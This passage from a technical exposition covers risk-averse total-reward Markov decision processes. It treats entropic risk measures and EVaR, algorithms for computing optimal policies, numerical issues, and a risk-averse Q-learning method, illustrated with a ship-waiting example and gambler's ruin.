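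The errors shrink at every step when suitably weighted. If errors on odd days are divided by 1.61, every update multiplies the largest weighted error by 0.923. But such weights exist only when the spectral radius is below 1, and we don't know at the outset which policies meet that condition.

The proof instead traps w_t between two sequences that converge to the same limit:

- **Upper bound.** Apply L* repeatedly, starting from 0 instead of −1. This amounts to pretending that an episode still running at the end of the horizon receives an infinite reward. The operator preserves order, so this sequence never drops below w_t. Its first step cannot go up, and so neither can any later step. Because w_t does not fall to minus infinity, the sequence converges, and its limit w* satisfies w* = L*w*.
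- **Lower bound.** Take the actions that attain the maximum in L*w* and follow them as a stationary policy, starting from −1. A fixed policy cannot do better than the best one for each horizon, so this sequence never exceeds w_t. The finite limit w* implies that the policy's spectral radius is below 1. With such a radius the starting point does not matter, so the sequence also converges to w*.

In the wait-or-leave problem at β = 0.25, all three sequences end at −1.868, the value of leaving. The upper bound starts 0, −0.105, −0.205 and reaches this value at the 57th update. The best value w_t reaches it at the 44th, and the lower bound, which is the value of always leaving, reaches it at the first. A captain who plans at most 43 days ahead should therefore wait, because the plan omits all later fees, while one who plans further ahead should leave at once.

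### The three algorithms

**Value iteration** applies w ← L*w repeatedly, starting from w = 0. Bertsekas's theorem gives convergence from any starting point without positive entries, although Su and colleagues call starting at zero essential because their convergence proof depends on it. Starting at zero is still useful because every iterate is then an upper bound on the best value.

The main practical risk is stopping too early. During the first 56 updates at β = 0.25, waiting looks better than leaving, so a program that stops when w changes by less than 0.01 would stop at the 44th update and choose waiting. A safer test is to compare the upper bound with the exact value of the current policy, which is a lower bound. After 50 updates, the upper bound corresponds to an ERM of −2.42, but the exact ERM of waiting is −2.68, so there may still be a better policy.

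**Policy iteration** alternates between evaluating the current policy exactly, by solving w = −(I − B)⁻¹b, and switching to the actions that attain the maximum in L*w. If the ship's initial policy is to wait and β = 0.25, the evaluation gives −1.952. Leaving gives −1.868, so the policy changes. In the next round, waiting one more day and then leaving gives 0.9461 × (−1.868) − 0.1051 = −1.873, which is worse than leaving immediately, so the algorithm stops. It always stops eventually because each change improves the value and there are finitely many deterministic policies.

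Policy iteration must start from a policy with a finite value. At β = 0.6, waiting has B = 1.0147 and b = 0.1127. Its true value is minus infinity, but solving the linear equation gives w = +7.65. This is far above the −4.48 for leaving, so policy iteration would keep the waiting policy and stop there, even though it is the worst possible policy. Baier and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the equation has a solution with no positive entries exactly when the value is finite, so a program can detect the problem by checking w for positive entries.

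Su and colleagues have no practical recipe for finding a policy with a finite value to start from. There are several partial answers:

- Any policy that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps has a finite value, as leaving does here.
- If an optimal policy with a finite value exists, value iteration eventually finds one, so a program can run value iteration until its policy passes the sign check and then switch to policy iteration.
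- Bertsekas describes an asynchronous form of policy iteration, developed with Huizhen Yu for other models, that does not need such a starting policy. It also works for exponential costs under the conditions of his main theorem.

**Linear programming** finds w* in one calculation:

minimize Σ w(s), subject to w(s) ≥ (B_a w − b_a)(s) for every state s and action a.

Here B_a and b_a are the matrix and vector for always taking action a. The program has one variable per state and one constraint per state-action pair. In each state, an action whose constraint holds with equality at the solution is optimal. Bertsekas shows that the solution is the same for any positive weights on the states in the sum. Linear programs for this kind of problem go back to a 1979 paper by Denardo and Rothblum.

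At β = 0.25, the program for the port is to minimize w subject to

- w ≥ 0.9461w − 0.1051, from waiting, which simplifies to w ≥ −1.952, and
- w ≥ −1.868, from leaving.

The solution is w = −1.868, and only the constraint for leaving holds with equality. The ERM is −(1/0.25) · log(1.868) = −2.5, as expected.

The linear program also handles waiting correctly at β = 0.6. Since B is above 1, the constraint for waiting becomes w ≤ 7.65, which has no effect on the minimum. The solution is −4.48, the value of leaving. If waiting were the only action, w could fall without limit, and the solver would report an unbounded problem.

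The linear program can also be unbounded when a good policy exists. Suppose the ship could also sail to a second port, where waiting is the only option. At β = 0.6, the value there is minus infinity. The sum in the linear program includes that value, so the program is unbounded even though the captain can avoid the second port by leaving from the first. The fix is to remove all states whose value is minus infinity, along with every action that can lead to them, and solve the program again.

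| β | B for waiting | w, wait | w, leave | Best action | Best ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.918 | −1.247 | −1.284 | Wait | −2.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.937 | −1.645 | −1.649 | Wait | −2.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.946 | −1.952 | −1.868 | Leave | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | −20.67 | −3.490 | Leave | −2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.015 | −∞ | −4.482 | Leave | −2.5 |

The two actions are equally good when 0.1 · exp(0.2β)/(1 − 0.9 · exp(0.2β)) equals exp(2.5β), which happens near β = 0.203.

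### Numerical accuracy

The entries of B and b contain exponentials, which a computer usually has to round. Su and colleagues say it is essential to study how rounding errors affect the algorithms, but leave this to future work. The port example shows where the errors matter.

Near β = 0.203, a tiny error can change the recommended action, but this does little harm because the two actions are almost equally good there. Errors matter much more when the spectral radius is close to 1. For the waiting policy, a small error in B changes w by a relative amount of about 1/(1 − B) times the error. At β = 0.5, that factor is 187. Rounding B from 0.9947 to 0.99 changes the ERM of waiting from −6.06 to −4.81, and rounding it to 1 makes the value infinite. The spectral radius is therefore worth calculating for the recommended policy and its closest competitors.

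Large returns cause numerical problems. At β = 1, a single cost of 1,000 gives exp(1,000), which is too large for double precision. Large gains bring w too close to zero. At β = 0.1, policies worth 250 and 300 have exponential values of about −1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ and −9 × 10⁻¹⁴, which a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ cannot distinguish. Value iteration can avoid both problems by storing v instead of w and factoring out the largest exponential before adding the terms. For a linear program, one can rescale the variable for each state by a rough estimate of its value.

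Exact calculation is hard in general because the exponentials are usually irrational. *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2023) proves that an algorithm can always decide whether the best ERM exceeds a given threshold in two-player games with non-negative rewards, but the proof for the general case depends on Schanuel's conjecture in number theory. *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (2025) removes this dependence when β is algebraic (a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients) and the base of the exponential is e or algebraic. These results show that an exact method exists, but they do not bound the rounding errors of an ordinary solver.

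In some problems, a suitable choice of β makes the weights rational. All rewards in the port example are multiples of 0.1. If exp(0.1β) = 1.025 (β ≈ 0.247), the weight is exactly 1.025² for a day of waiting and 1.025²⁵ for leaving. Every coefficient in the linear program is then a fraction, so a solver that uses exact fractions makes no rounding errors. Baier and colleagues prove that with such rational weights and probabilities, the exact value of a fixed policy that is sure to end can be computed in polynomial time.

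## Setting the risk level with entropic value-at-risk

All the algorithms in the previous section need a value of β, and the right value is rarely obvious because it depends on the scale of the returns. When Hau and colleagues tested a plain ERM policy on discounted problems, they set β to 0.5 arbitrarily because no general method exists to match β to a given α. In the machine replacement problem, where returns are in single digits, this policy scored about the same as the one that optimizes EVaR at α = 10% (−6.72 against −6.73). In the river problem, where returns are in the hundreds, it did much worse than a policy that ignores risk.

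With EVaR, the decision maker instead chooses α, which does not depend on units. EVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as α approaches 0. *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (2025) explains that the β in EVaR's definition is an internal variable that the optimization sets.

One way to interpret α is as an upper limit on the chance of a return below the EVaR, but the true chance can be far lower. For the ship that always waits, the return is below the 20% EVaR of −7.68 in only 1.8% of episodes.

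α can also be read as the size of a stress test. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) points out that, because EVaR is a worst-case average, choosing α is equivalent to choosing how far the true distribution may be from the assumed one. At α = 20%, the limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence is log(1/α) = 1.61. In the worst distribution within that limit, the waiting ship's port opens with probability 0.026 per day instead of 0.1. The average wait is then 38 days and costs 7.68, which is the EVaR. The owner can therefore ask whether a 2.6% daily chance of opening is worth preparing for, which is easier to discuss than a value of β.

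### From EVaR to a series of ERM problems

Finding the best policy for EVaR means maximizing over both the policy and β. The order of the two maximizations makes no difference, so one can find the best policy for each β first:

max over π of EVaR_α[X] = sup over β > 0 of h(β), where h(β) = (best ERM at β) + log(α)/β.

Computing h(β) for one β means solving one ERM problem, for example with the linear program from the previous section. The remaining step is a one-dimensional search over β.

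Standard search methods can fail here because h can have several peaks. In the port problem at α = 99%, which is almost risk-neutral, waiting is best for small β, and h peaks at −2.28 near β = 0.07. It then falls to −2.55 at β = 0.203, where leaving becomes the better action, and then rises towards −2.5. A search that started at a large β and only moved uphill would return the policy of leaving and miss the better policy of waiting.

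A fixed β can give a policy an ERM of minus infinity, as β = 0.6 does for waiting. EVaR avoids this problem because, in a transient MDP with finitely many states, every stationary policy has a finite ERM when β is small enough, and one finite value makes the supremum finite.

### The grid

Su and colleagues evaluate h on a finite grid of values β₀ < β₁ < … < β_K, which they space so that the best grid point loses at most δ compared with the true supremum. The spacing follows from two facts. The best ERM never rises as β grows, and the penalty log(α)/β never falls. For any β between two neighbouring grid points, therefore,

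h(β) ≤ (best ERM at β_k) + log(α)/β_{k+1} = h(β_k) + log(1/α) · (1/β_k − 1/β_{k+1}).

The last term is the most that one can lose by using β_k instead of β. Setting it equal to δ gives

1/β_{k+1} = 1/β_k − δ/log(1/α).

Each step thus lowers 1/β by the same amount, so the gaps between points widen as β grows. The grid can stop once β reaches log(1/α)/δ, because the penalty is then at most δ and a larger β could gain no more than that.

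Since 1/β starts at 1/β₀ and falls in equal steps, the grid needs about 1/z points, where z = β₀δ/log(1/α). In *Stationary Policies are Optimal in Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with EVaR*, Su and colleagues give a larger number, log(z)/log(1 − z), as sufficient. Their formula uses a growth factor of 1/(1 − z) for β at every step, which is correct for the first step, but β grows by a larger factor at later steps.

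Hau and colleagues introduced this spacing for discounted problems and compared it with the same number of evenly spaced points between 0 and 10. In one inventory problem, the even grid led to a policy with an EVaR of 43.2, compared with 67.4 for their grid. In the other four problems, the two grids gave similar results.

### Finding the smallest β

The grid also needs a β₀ small enough that nothing below it matters. For β below β₀, h(β) is at most the best mean plus log(α)/β₀. The loss from ignoring these values is therefore at most δ if

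(best mean) − (best ERM at β₀) ≤ δ.

The algorithm starts with any β₀ and halves it until this condition holds. The halving must eventually end because the ERM approaches the mean as β goes to zero. The theorem stating the guarantee prints this condition with its sign reversed, but the algorithm and the proof both use the form given here.

Discounted problems require no search. If the returns lie in a range of width Δ, the mean and the ERM differ by at most βΔ²/8, so Hau and colleagues can start at 8δ/Δ². Total rewards often have no such range. For example, the ship's wait can last arbitrarily long. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025) treat the case where the transition probabilities are unknown and β₀ has to come from data.

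### The port at α = 20%

Suppose the owner wants a policy within δ = 0.1 of the best EVaR. The best mean is −2. The search starts at β₀ = 1, and the gap between the best mean and the best ERM stays at 0.5 through β₀ = 0.25. The next three halvings reduce the gap to 0.27, 0.12 and 0.06, so the search stops at β₀ = 1/32, after five halvings in total.

The grid from there to β = 16.1 has 516 points, while the formula of Su and colleagues would give 3,213. A smaller δ gives greater precision but requires both a finer grid and a lower starting point. For δ = 0.01, β₀ falls to 1/256 and the grid needs about 41,000 points.

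A known policy can shorten the grid considerably. Let m be the best mean and e the known policy's EVaR. For β below log(1/α)/(m − e), the penalty alone makes h(β) less than e, so the grid can start at this bound and needs only (m − e)/δ points. Leaving has an EVaR of −2.5, so the grid can start at β = 3.2 and needs five points.

Leaving is the best policy at every point of this short grid. Its ERM is −2.5 at every β because its cost is certain, so h(β) = −2.5 − 1.609/β, which rises with β but never reaches −2.5. At the last grid point, h(β) is −2.6, which is 0.1 below the true EVaR of leaving. The chosen policy is optimal, but the grid slightly underestimates its EVaR, so it is worth recalculating that value separately.

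For constant waiting, by contrast, ERM_β + log(0.2)/β reaches its maximum of −7.68 at a finite β ≈ 0.395. Below that value the penalty log(0.2)/β dominates, and above it the ERM falls steeply.

### How close EVaR is to CVaR

Hau and colleagues write that EVaR approximates CVaR very closely in many settings, but that they know of no systematic analysis of the error. For the sum of five normal rewards described earlier, the EVaR at α = 10% is −4.8 and the CVaR is −3.9.

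The approximation is much worse for the waiting ship:

| α | VaR | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.4 | −3.31 | −5.19 |
| 20% | −3.2 | −5.05 | −7.68 |
| 10% | −4.4 | −6.37 | −9.38 |
| 1% | −8.8 | −10.74 | −14.60 |

At α = 20%, the EVaR is 52% higher than the CVaR and equal to the CVaR at α = 5%. The gap arises because the probability of a very long wait falls more slowly than the tail of a normal distribution, and Marthe and colleagues note that bounds of this type are more accurate for light tails.

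An owner should wait if α is above 28% under VaR, but only if it is above 77% under CVaR or 97% under EVaR. Someone who uses the α from a CVaR rule for EVaR will be far more cautious than intended.

The gap between EVaR and CVaR also varies widely across the five test problems of Hau and colleagues. For the policy that optimizes EVaR at α = 10%, EVaR and CVaR were 189 and 195 in one inventory problem, 303 and 382 in the river problem, and −6.73 and −4.62 in machine replacement. That policy still had the best CVaR, or tied for it, in three problems and was within 5% of the best in the other two. EVaR can therefore be a good guide for choosing a policy even when it is a poor estimate of that policy's CVaR.

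### Gambler's ruin

Su and colleagues use a gambling problem to show how α changes behaviour. A gambler starts with a random amount of capital and decides before each round how much of it to bet. The gambler wins the amount of the bet with probability 0.68 and otherwise loses it. The game ends when the gambler quits, reaches the cap of 7 or goes broke. The reward is the final capital, or −1 for going broke. Su and colleagues simulate the resulting policies over 7,000 episodes.

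The odds favour the gambler, so many small bets are safer than one large bet, and no optimal policy ever bets more than 1. The policies differ in when to stop:

| α | Best policy for EVaR | Result when starting with 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or 70% | Bet 1 until reaching 7 or going broke | 7 (90%) or broke (10%) |
| 40% | Bet 1, but quit when only 1 is left | 7 (79%) or 1 (21%) |
| 20% | Quit at once | 3 |

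When the agent starts with 3, lowering α from 70% to 40% removes the risk of ruin and reduces the average reward only from 6.2 to 5.7. Lowering α further to 20% nearly halves the average reward, to 3.

These three policies are also the only optimal ones for the ERM. Betting to the end is best for β below 0.345, quitting with 1 left is best between 0.345 and 0.754, and quitting at once is best above 0.754. This last threshold is log(0.68/0.32), above which a bet of 1 raises the expectation of exp(−βX) even when going broke is impossible. A grid with hundreds of β values would therefore require solving hundreds of ERM problems to find the same three policies.

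### Computing every ERM-optimal policy

Marthe and colleagues avoid this repetition by looking for breakpoints, the values of β at which the best policy changes. The optimality front consists of the best policies and the range of β over which each is best. The gambler's front has three policies and two breakpoints, and the port's has two policies and one breakpoint.

Their results are for problems with a fixed number of steps. They prove that the front is finite, because two policies are equally good at β only if two sums of exponentials are equal, and such sums are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of β.

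They also prove how far β can move before the best action can change. Consider a single decision in which the best action has an ERM that is ΔU above that of the runner-up, and all returns lie in a range of width ΔR. If β rises by ε, the product of β and the ERM changes by at least ε times the lowest return and at most ε times the highest. The lead of the best action, measured in this product, is β · ΔU, and it can shrink by at most ε · ΔR. The action therefore stays best as long as

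ε < β · ΔU/ΔR.

The same limit applies when β falls. At β = 0, this formula gives a range of zero, but a separate bound gives 8ΔU/ΔR².

The search procedure FindBreaks uses this bound. It solves the decision at one β, jumps as far as the bound allows, and repeats. Near a breakpoint, ΔU and the jump size both approach zero, so the procedure moves in steps of a fixed minimum size until the best action changes. It can miss breakpoints that are closer together than this minimum.

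The full algorithm, DOLFIN, works backwards from the last step. For each state and each interval of β, it stores the entire distribution of the future return under the best policy. It can then calculate the ERM at another β with only a sum over that distribution. FindBreaks splits the interval wherever the best action changes.

The running time depends on the number of breakpoints. The proven upper bound on this number grows exponentially with the number of states and steps, but the number is small in practice. In random single-step problems, the average rose only from 1.25 to 2.36 as the number of actions rose from 5 to 50. An inventory problem with ten steps had 20 policies in its front. DOLFIN found the breakpoints of this problem to a given accuracy with up to 15 times fewer ERM evaluations than an even grid.

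### Using the front for other measures of risk

The front is useful because people often care about a quantity that is hard to optimize directly, such as VaR, CVaR or the threshold probability, which is the chance that the return is at most T. Chernoff's inequality uses the ERM to bound the threshold probability from above, so one approach is to find the policy with the lowest bound. Marthe and colleagues prove that searching a fine enough grid of β values gives a bound within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest.

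But the bound can be loose. For the waiting ship, the chance of a return of −2.4 or less is 31%, while the best Chernoff bound is 98%. One can instead calculate the true threshold probability, VaR or CVaR of every policy in the front and choose the best. Up to numerical accuracy, the result cannot be worse than the risk-neutral policy or the EVaR policy, since both are in the front.

In the inventory problem, Marthe and colleagues compared the front with several alternatives. The thresholds T are a quarter and a half of the best average return:

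| Method | P[X ≤ T], quarter | P[X ≤ T], half | CVaR, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy in the front | 0.0013% | 0.33% | 32.54 |
| Best Chernoff bound or EVaR | 0.0023% | 0.33% | 32.28 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.011% | 0.57% | 31.45 |
| Nested measure | 0.15% | 100% | 30.00 |
| True optimum | 0.00006% | 0.08% | Not given |

The front reduces the risk of a very poor result to about a ninth of the risk-neutral level. This risk is still 20 times the optimum at the lower threshold and four times at the higher one. The optimal policy takes past profits into account, which no policy in the front does. For CVaR, the gain over ignoring risk is only about 3%.

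In a second problem, an agent walks along a cliff towards a goal and receives a reward only at the end. Past rewards carry no information, and the best policy in the front reaches the true optimum. Under this policy the agent falls off the cliff in 3.72% of cases, compared with 4.50% under the risk-neutral policy. The paper gives 3.38% for the Chernoff method, which is below the stated optimum, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Optimizing EVaR works poorly here. At α = 10%, the EVaR-optimal policy has a CVaR of −0.08, against 0.08 for the risk-neutral policy and 0.11 for the best in the front.

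If a contract requires the best possible VaR, the front may not be good enough. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) optimizes VaR directly for problems with a fixed number of steps. It searches over target levels and, for each one, minimizes the probability of falling below it. This requires a larger state space, as optimizing CVaR does.

DOLFIN does not apply directly to total rewards, which have no fixed last step, but the same idea works with the grid of Su and colleagues. The grid produces a list of policies, and one can simulate each distinct policy and compare them by the risk measure one cares about. The full grid is better for this than the shortened one, which leaves out small values of β. In the port problem at α = 80%, leaving has the higher EVaR, at −2.5 against −3.57 for waiting. Both policies are on the list, and at the same α their CVaRs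 are −2.5 for leaving and −2.42 for waiting, so waiting is better for an owner who cares about CVaR.

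## Learning a policy from samples

The algorithms described so far need to know the transition probabilities. Someone who can only observe or simulate the process can instead estimate the values of actions from samples. Each sample records the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′ for one step. In *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Su and colleagues adapt Q-learning, a standard method, to the ERM and EVaR of total rewards. They know of no earlier method for this criterion that works without a model.

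Q-learning stores an estimate q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each sample, it calculates the residual

z = r + (max over a′ of q(s′, a′)) − q(s, a),

which is the gap between the value that the sample suggests and the current estimate. Ordinary Q-learning then closes part of the gap with the update q ← q + ηz, where η is the step size. (Su and colleagues print this update with a minus sign, which would widen the gap.) Over many samples, the estimate settles at the average of the suggested values.

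Applying the ERM formula to each sample and then averaging the results gives the mean, with no risk aversion, instead of the ERM. For a single value x, the logarithm cancels the exponential, so −(1/β) · log exp(−βx) = x.

### The exponential loss

A risk measure is elicitable if it is the number y that minimizes the expected value of some loss function. For example, the mean minimizes the expected squared error. The ERM minimizes the expectation of ℓ_β(X − y), where

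ℓ_β(z) = (exp(−βz) − 1)/β + z.

To check this, we set the derivative of the expected loss with respect to y to zero. This gives E[exp(−β(X − y))] = 1, so y = −(1/β) · log E[exp(−βX)], which is the ERM. The minimum is unique because the loss is strictly convex. At the minimum, the expected loss equals the mean minus the ERM, which is 0.68 for constant waiting at β = 0.25.

The loss is larger for a result below the estimate than for one equally far above it. At β = 0.25, a result 4 below the estimate has a loss of 2.87, and a result 4 above it has a loss of 1.47. For small β, the loss is close to βz²/2, so errors of equal size in either direction have nearly equal losses.

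An expected loss is an average, so a program can reduce it with stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small step downhill after each sample. The slope of ℓ_β is 1 − exp(−βz), and the update becomes

q ← q + η · (1 − exp(−βz)).

CVaR and EVaR are not elicitable on their own, so the method learns the ERM at many values of β and obtains EVaR from those.

### One update for the waiting ship

Suppose β = 0.25 and the current estimates are −2 for waiting and −2.5 for leaving. The ship waits one more day. If the port stays closed, the residual is −0.2 − 2 + 2 = −0.2. If the port opens, the future is worth 0 and the residual is −0.2 + 0 + 2 = 1.8.

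The table compares the resulting changes in the estimate for waiting. For small residuals, the new update changes the estimate by about ηβz, so its step size here is four times larger, which makes the columns comparable.

| Outcome | Probability | Residual | Ordinary change, η = 0.1 | ERM change, η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port stays closed | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.0200 | −0.0205 |
| Port opens | 0.1 | 1.8 | +0.1800 | +0.1449 |
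| Average | | 0 | 0 | −0.0040 |

The ordinary update leaves an estimate of −2 unchanged on average, because −2 is the mean return from waiting. The ERM update gives less weight to the better-than-expected outcome, so the estimate keeps falling. If waiting were the only action, the estimate would settle at the ERM of −2.68.

When leaving is available, the estimate for waiting settles at −2.51, the value of waiting one more day and then leaving. Leaving is worth −2.5, so the learner has to detect a difference of only 0.01. This is hard because the updates are noisy. When the estimate for waiting is near −2.5, an update lowers it by 0.0024η on average, but the typical random change is about 60 times larger. Wrongly choosing to wait lowers the ERM by more than 0.01, because a stationary policy that waits today also waits on every later day, which gives an ERM of −2.68.

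The section on known models used the exponential value −exp(−βq). For small steps, the update moves this value a fraction βη of the way towards the value computed from the sample. Learning the ERM is thus close to ordinary averaging of exponential values, but the program stores q, which avoids most of the very large and very small numbers.

### The algorithm line by line

The inputs are a set of β values, a stream of samples, the step sizes, and a lower and an upper bound on the residuals, z_min and z_max. The algorithm of Su and colleagues then works as follows:

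1. Set q(s, a, β) to 0 for every state, action and β.
2. Read the next sample, and go through all entries of the table.
3. Select the entries whose state and action match the sample, one for each β.
4. Calculate the residual z for each of these entries.
5. If z is below z_min or above z_max, stop and return −∞ for that β.
6. Otherwise, add η · (1 − exp(−βz)) to the entry.
7. Leave all other entries unchanged, and return to line 2.

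The learned policy takes the action with the highest estimate in each state.

Every sample updates the estimates for all β at once, so a longer list of β values requires more memory and computation but no more data. The samples may come from any policy, such as random exploration, or from old records. The risk aversion applies only to the learned policy, not to data collection. To learn that a robot should stay away from a cliff, the algorithm needs samples in which a robot goes over it, and these should come from a simulator or existing records if a fall is expensive.

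### Learning for EVaR

The EVaR version takes a risk level α, a precision δ and a smallest β value, β₀. It runs the ERM algorithm for each β in the grid from the previous section. As with a known model, it returns the policy for the β that maximizes log(α)/β plus the ERM from the start of the episode.

If the starting state is random, the ERM from the start also depends on the probabilities of the starting states, which the user must know or estimate. When the result at one β is −∞, the search moves on to the others. This does no harm unless chance caused the result, in which case the search may miss the best β.

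The highest of several hundred noisy estimates also tends to be too high, so it is worth simulating the chosen policy on new episodes and calculating its EVaR from those.

### What the convergence theorem requires

Su and colleagues prove that the ERM estimates converge to the exact values with probability 1. The theorem holds for a fixed β under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, the MDP is transient, and the best ERM is finite from every state-action pair.
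- The estimates form a table with a separate entry for each pair.
- The next state in each sample follows the true transition probabilities, whatever happened earlier.
- For each pair, the step sizes used on its visits add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum. Using 1/n on the nth visit meets this condition, but a constant step size does not.
- Every residual stays between z_min and z_max.

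Su and colleagues explain the third condition as a requirement to visit every pair infinitely often. This requirement follows from the condition on step sizes rather than from the third condition's formula, because finitely many step sizes cannot add up to infinity.

The first condition excludes some problems that have a good solution. For example, it excludes the earlier example with a second port at β = 0.6, even though the captain can avoid that port.

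For EVaR, the corresponding result is convergence to a policy within δ of the best, provided that β₀ is small enough.

### Why the proof does not need a contraction

A contraction is an update that shrinks the largest error by at least a fixed factor, as updates in discounted problems do. Updates for total rewards don't always do this, as the rented deck example showed.

With a known model, one can weight the errors so that they shrink, but choosing the weights requires the transition probabilities. Su and colleagues therefore use monotonicity and boundedness instead of contraction.

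Let H be the average update, so that Hq = q + ξ · E[1 − exp(−βz)] for a small constant ξ. The proof uses three facts:

- **Order.** If one table of estimates is nowhere above another, the same is true after applying H to both.
- **One fixed point.** Only the exact values q* satisfy Hq = q.
- **Limited shifts.** Adding a constant g to every estimate raises Hq by at most g, and subtracting g lowers it by at most g.

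Suppose the estimates always stay between q* − g and q* + g. Applying H to the upper limit cannot raise it, because H(q* + g) ≤ Hq* + g = q* + g. By the order property, further applications cannot raise it either. Applying H repeatedly therefore brings the upper limit down to a fixed point, which must be q*, and brings the lower limit up to q* in the same way. As the step sizes shrink, the random noise averages out and the estimates follow these limits to q*.

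This argument requires the estimates to stay bounded, so the theorem has to assume that they do. Bounding the residuals is enough to guarantee this. When the port opens, the residual for waiting is −0.2 − q, so an upper bound on the residual gives a lower bound on q. Working backwards from the final state bounds the estimates in the same way for any transient MDP.

Two details in the published proof need correcting, but the result still holds. To prove the order property, Su and colleagues write Hq as a weighted average of q and its target, and use the same weights for both tables even though the weights depend on the estimates. A direct calculation avoids this problem. Raising q(s, a) alone by a small amount changes its updated value by at least 1 − ξβ · E[exp(−βz)] times that amount. This factor is not negative if ξ is at most exp(βz_min)/β. Raising the estimates for the next state cannot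 lower the updated value.

Adding g to q raises Hq by at most g, because the final state always keeps the value 0. The proof of the third property has "exactly g" instead, which would make q* + g a second fixed point. The bound "at most g" is enough for the argument.

### How long convergence can take

The theorem does not give the number of samples needed, and two sequences of step sizes that both meet its conditions can behave very differently. In the port example at β = 0.25, with all estimates starting at 0, exact updates make waiting look better than leaving for the first 43 rounds. Each learning step covers only a fraction βη of an exact update, so these fractions must sum to about 45 before leaving looks better.

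If η = 1/n on the nth sample of waiting, the sum of the η values grows so slowly that this takes about 10⁷⁸ samples. If η = 4/n^0.6, it takes about 1,500. Both figures ignore random noise, and reliably distinguishing −2.5 from −2.51 takes more than 1,500 samples.

The step size should also depend on β. With the same η for every β, learning at β = 1/32 is about eight times slower than at β = 1/4. A step size proportional to 1/β removes this difference, and the theorem still holds because it applies to each β separately.

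The scale of the rewards matters for a related reason. The term 1 − exp(−βz) is never above 1, so an update can raise an estimate by at most η. With η = 1/n, an action worth 300 would still have an estimate below 15 after a million updates. Decreases have no such limit, and at β = 0.25 a residual of −40 lowers the estimate by about 22,000η. Undoing that could take an extremely large number of updates. Sensible bounds on the residuals prevent such jumps.

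### Choosing the bounds and the smallest β

Su and colleagues acknowledge that users have to choose z_min, z_max and β₀ without a reliable method. If the bounds are too tight, the algorithm may return −∞ when the true value is finite. For example, if waiting is the ship's only option and β = 0.5, its value is −6.06, but the residual on the day the port opens eventually reaches 5.86, so an upper bound of 3 would make the algorithm return −∞.

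If the bounds are too wide, the algorithm takes a long time to detect that a value is infinite. Suppose again that the ship can only wait, and that the step size is 1/(βn^0.6). Ignoring noise, the estimate after 5,000 samples is about −4.0 at β = 0.5 and −4.8 at β = 0.6. Both are still falling slowly, but the estimate at β = 0.5 will converge to −6.06, while the one at β = 0.6 will fall without limit. With an upper bound of 10, the algorithm would report the infinite value at β = 0.6 only after about 120,000 samples.

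Random noise makes the two cases even harder to tell apart, because an unlucky series of samples can push a residual out of bounds even when the true value is finite. Su and colleagues say that detecting such cases is useful but challenging, and leave it to future work.

They suggest a preliminary run to choose the bounds. It estimates c, the highest average return of any state-action pair, and the smallest and largest returns, x_min and x_max. The bounds are then

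±(2 · max(|c − βd|, |c|) + largest absolute reward), with d = (x_max − x_min)²/8.

These bounds and the suggested β₀ = 8δ/(x_max − x_min)² reuse the previous section's reasoning for discounted problems. That reasoning does not apply to the ship because its return is unbounded.

Another problem with the printed procedure for the preliminary run is that it estimates x_min and x_max by summing the rewards of each state-action pair over all samples, without resetting the sums when an episode ends. After 1,000 samples of each action in the port, the sums are −200 for waiting and −2,500 for leaving. At δ = 0.1, these sums give β₀ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1/32 from the exact method in the previous section. The grid for α = 20% would then have more than 100 million points, and the bounds on the residuals at β = 0.25 would be about ±330,000.

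To estimate c, the procedure runs the ERM algorithm at a very small β, printed as 1^(−10). This equals 1, so Su and colleagues probably meant 10^(−10). But at that value the estimates would hardly move from zero unless the step sizes were larger by a factor of about 1/β. The procedure is therefore worth comparing with the code in their supplementary material before anyone reuses it.

A more careful way to choose β₀ is to halve it until the learned ERM is within δ of the learned mean, as one does when the model is known. Su and colleagues point out that this requires running Q-learning several times. They doubt that a proper method exists that needs neither a model nor further assumptions about the MDP.

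### Cliff walking and gambler's ruin

Su and colleagues test the EVaR algorithm on two small problems. In their version of cliff walking, an agent moves around a grid towards a goal with a reward of 2. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.91 and in each of the other three with probability 0.03. Five cliff cells carry penalties between 0.5 and 0.9 and send the agent back to a fixed cell in the corner. One other cell gives a reward of 0.004. The agent starts in a random cell, and rewards are not discounted. The second problem is the gambler's ruin from the previous section.

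The main check compares the learned EVaR with the value from the linear program, which uses the true probabilities. The difference falls to about zero after 20,000 samples in cliff walking at α = 30%, and after 30,000 in gambler's ruin at α = 40%. Su's dissertation, *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives the same sample counts with the two values of α swapped.

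These sample counts are modest, but the problems are small. The cliff grid has four actions and 48 cells besides the goal, so 20,000 samples average about 100 per state-action pair. Gambler's ruin has only 29 pairs, so 30,000 samples average about 1,000 per pair.

Su and colleagues repeated the cliff-walking experiment at α = 30% with six random seeds to measure how much the result depends on chance. The standard deviation of the EVaR was 0.021, small compared with the goal reward of 2. They note that the algorithm can still learn different policies depending on the step sizes and the number of samples.

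They also simulated the learned cliff-walking policies for α = 20% and α = 60% over 48,000 episodes of 20,000 steps each:

| Policy learned for | Range of returns | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 20% | Above 0, up to 2 | 1.92 | 0.228 |
| α = 60% | Above −1, up to 2 | −0.074 | 0.228 |

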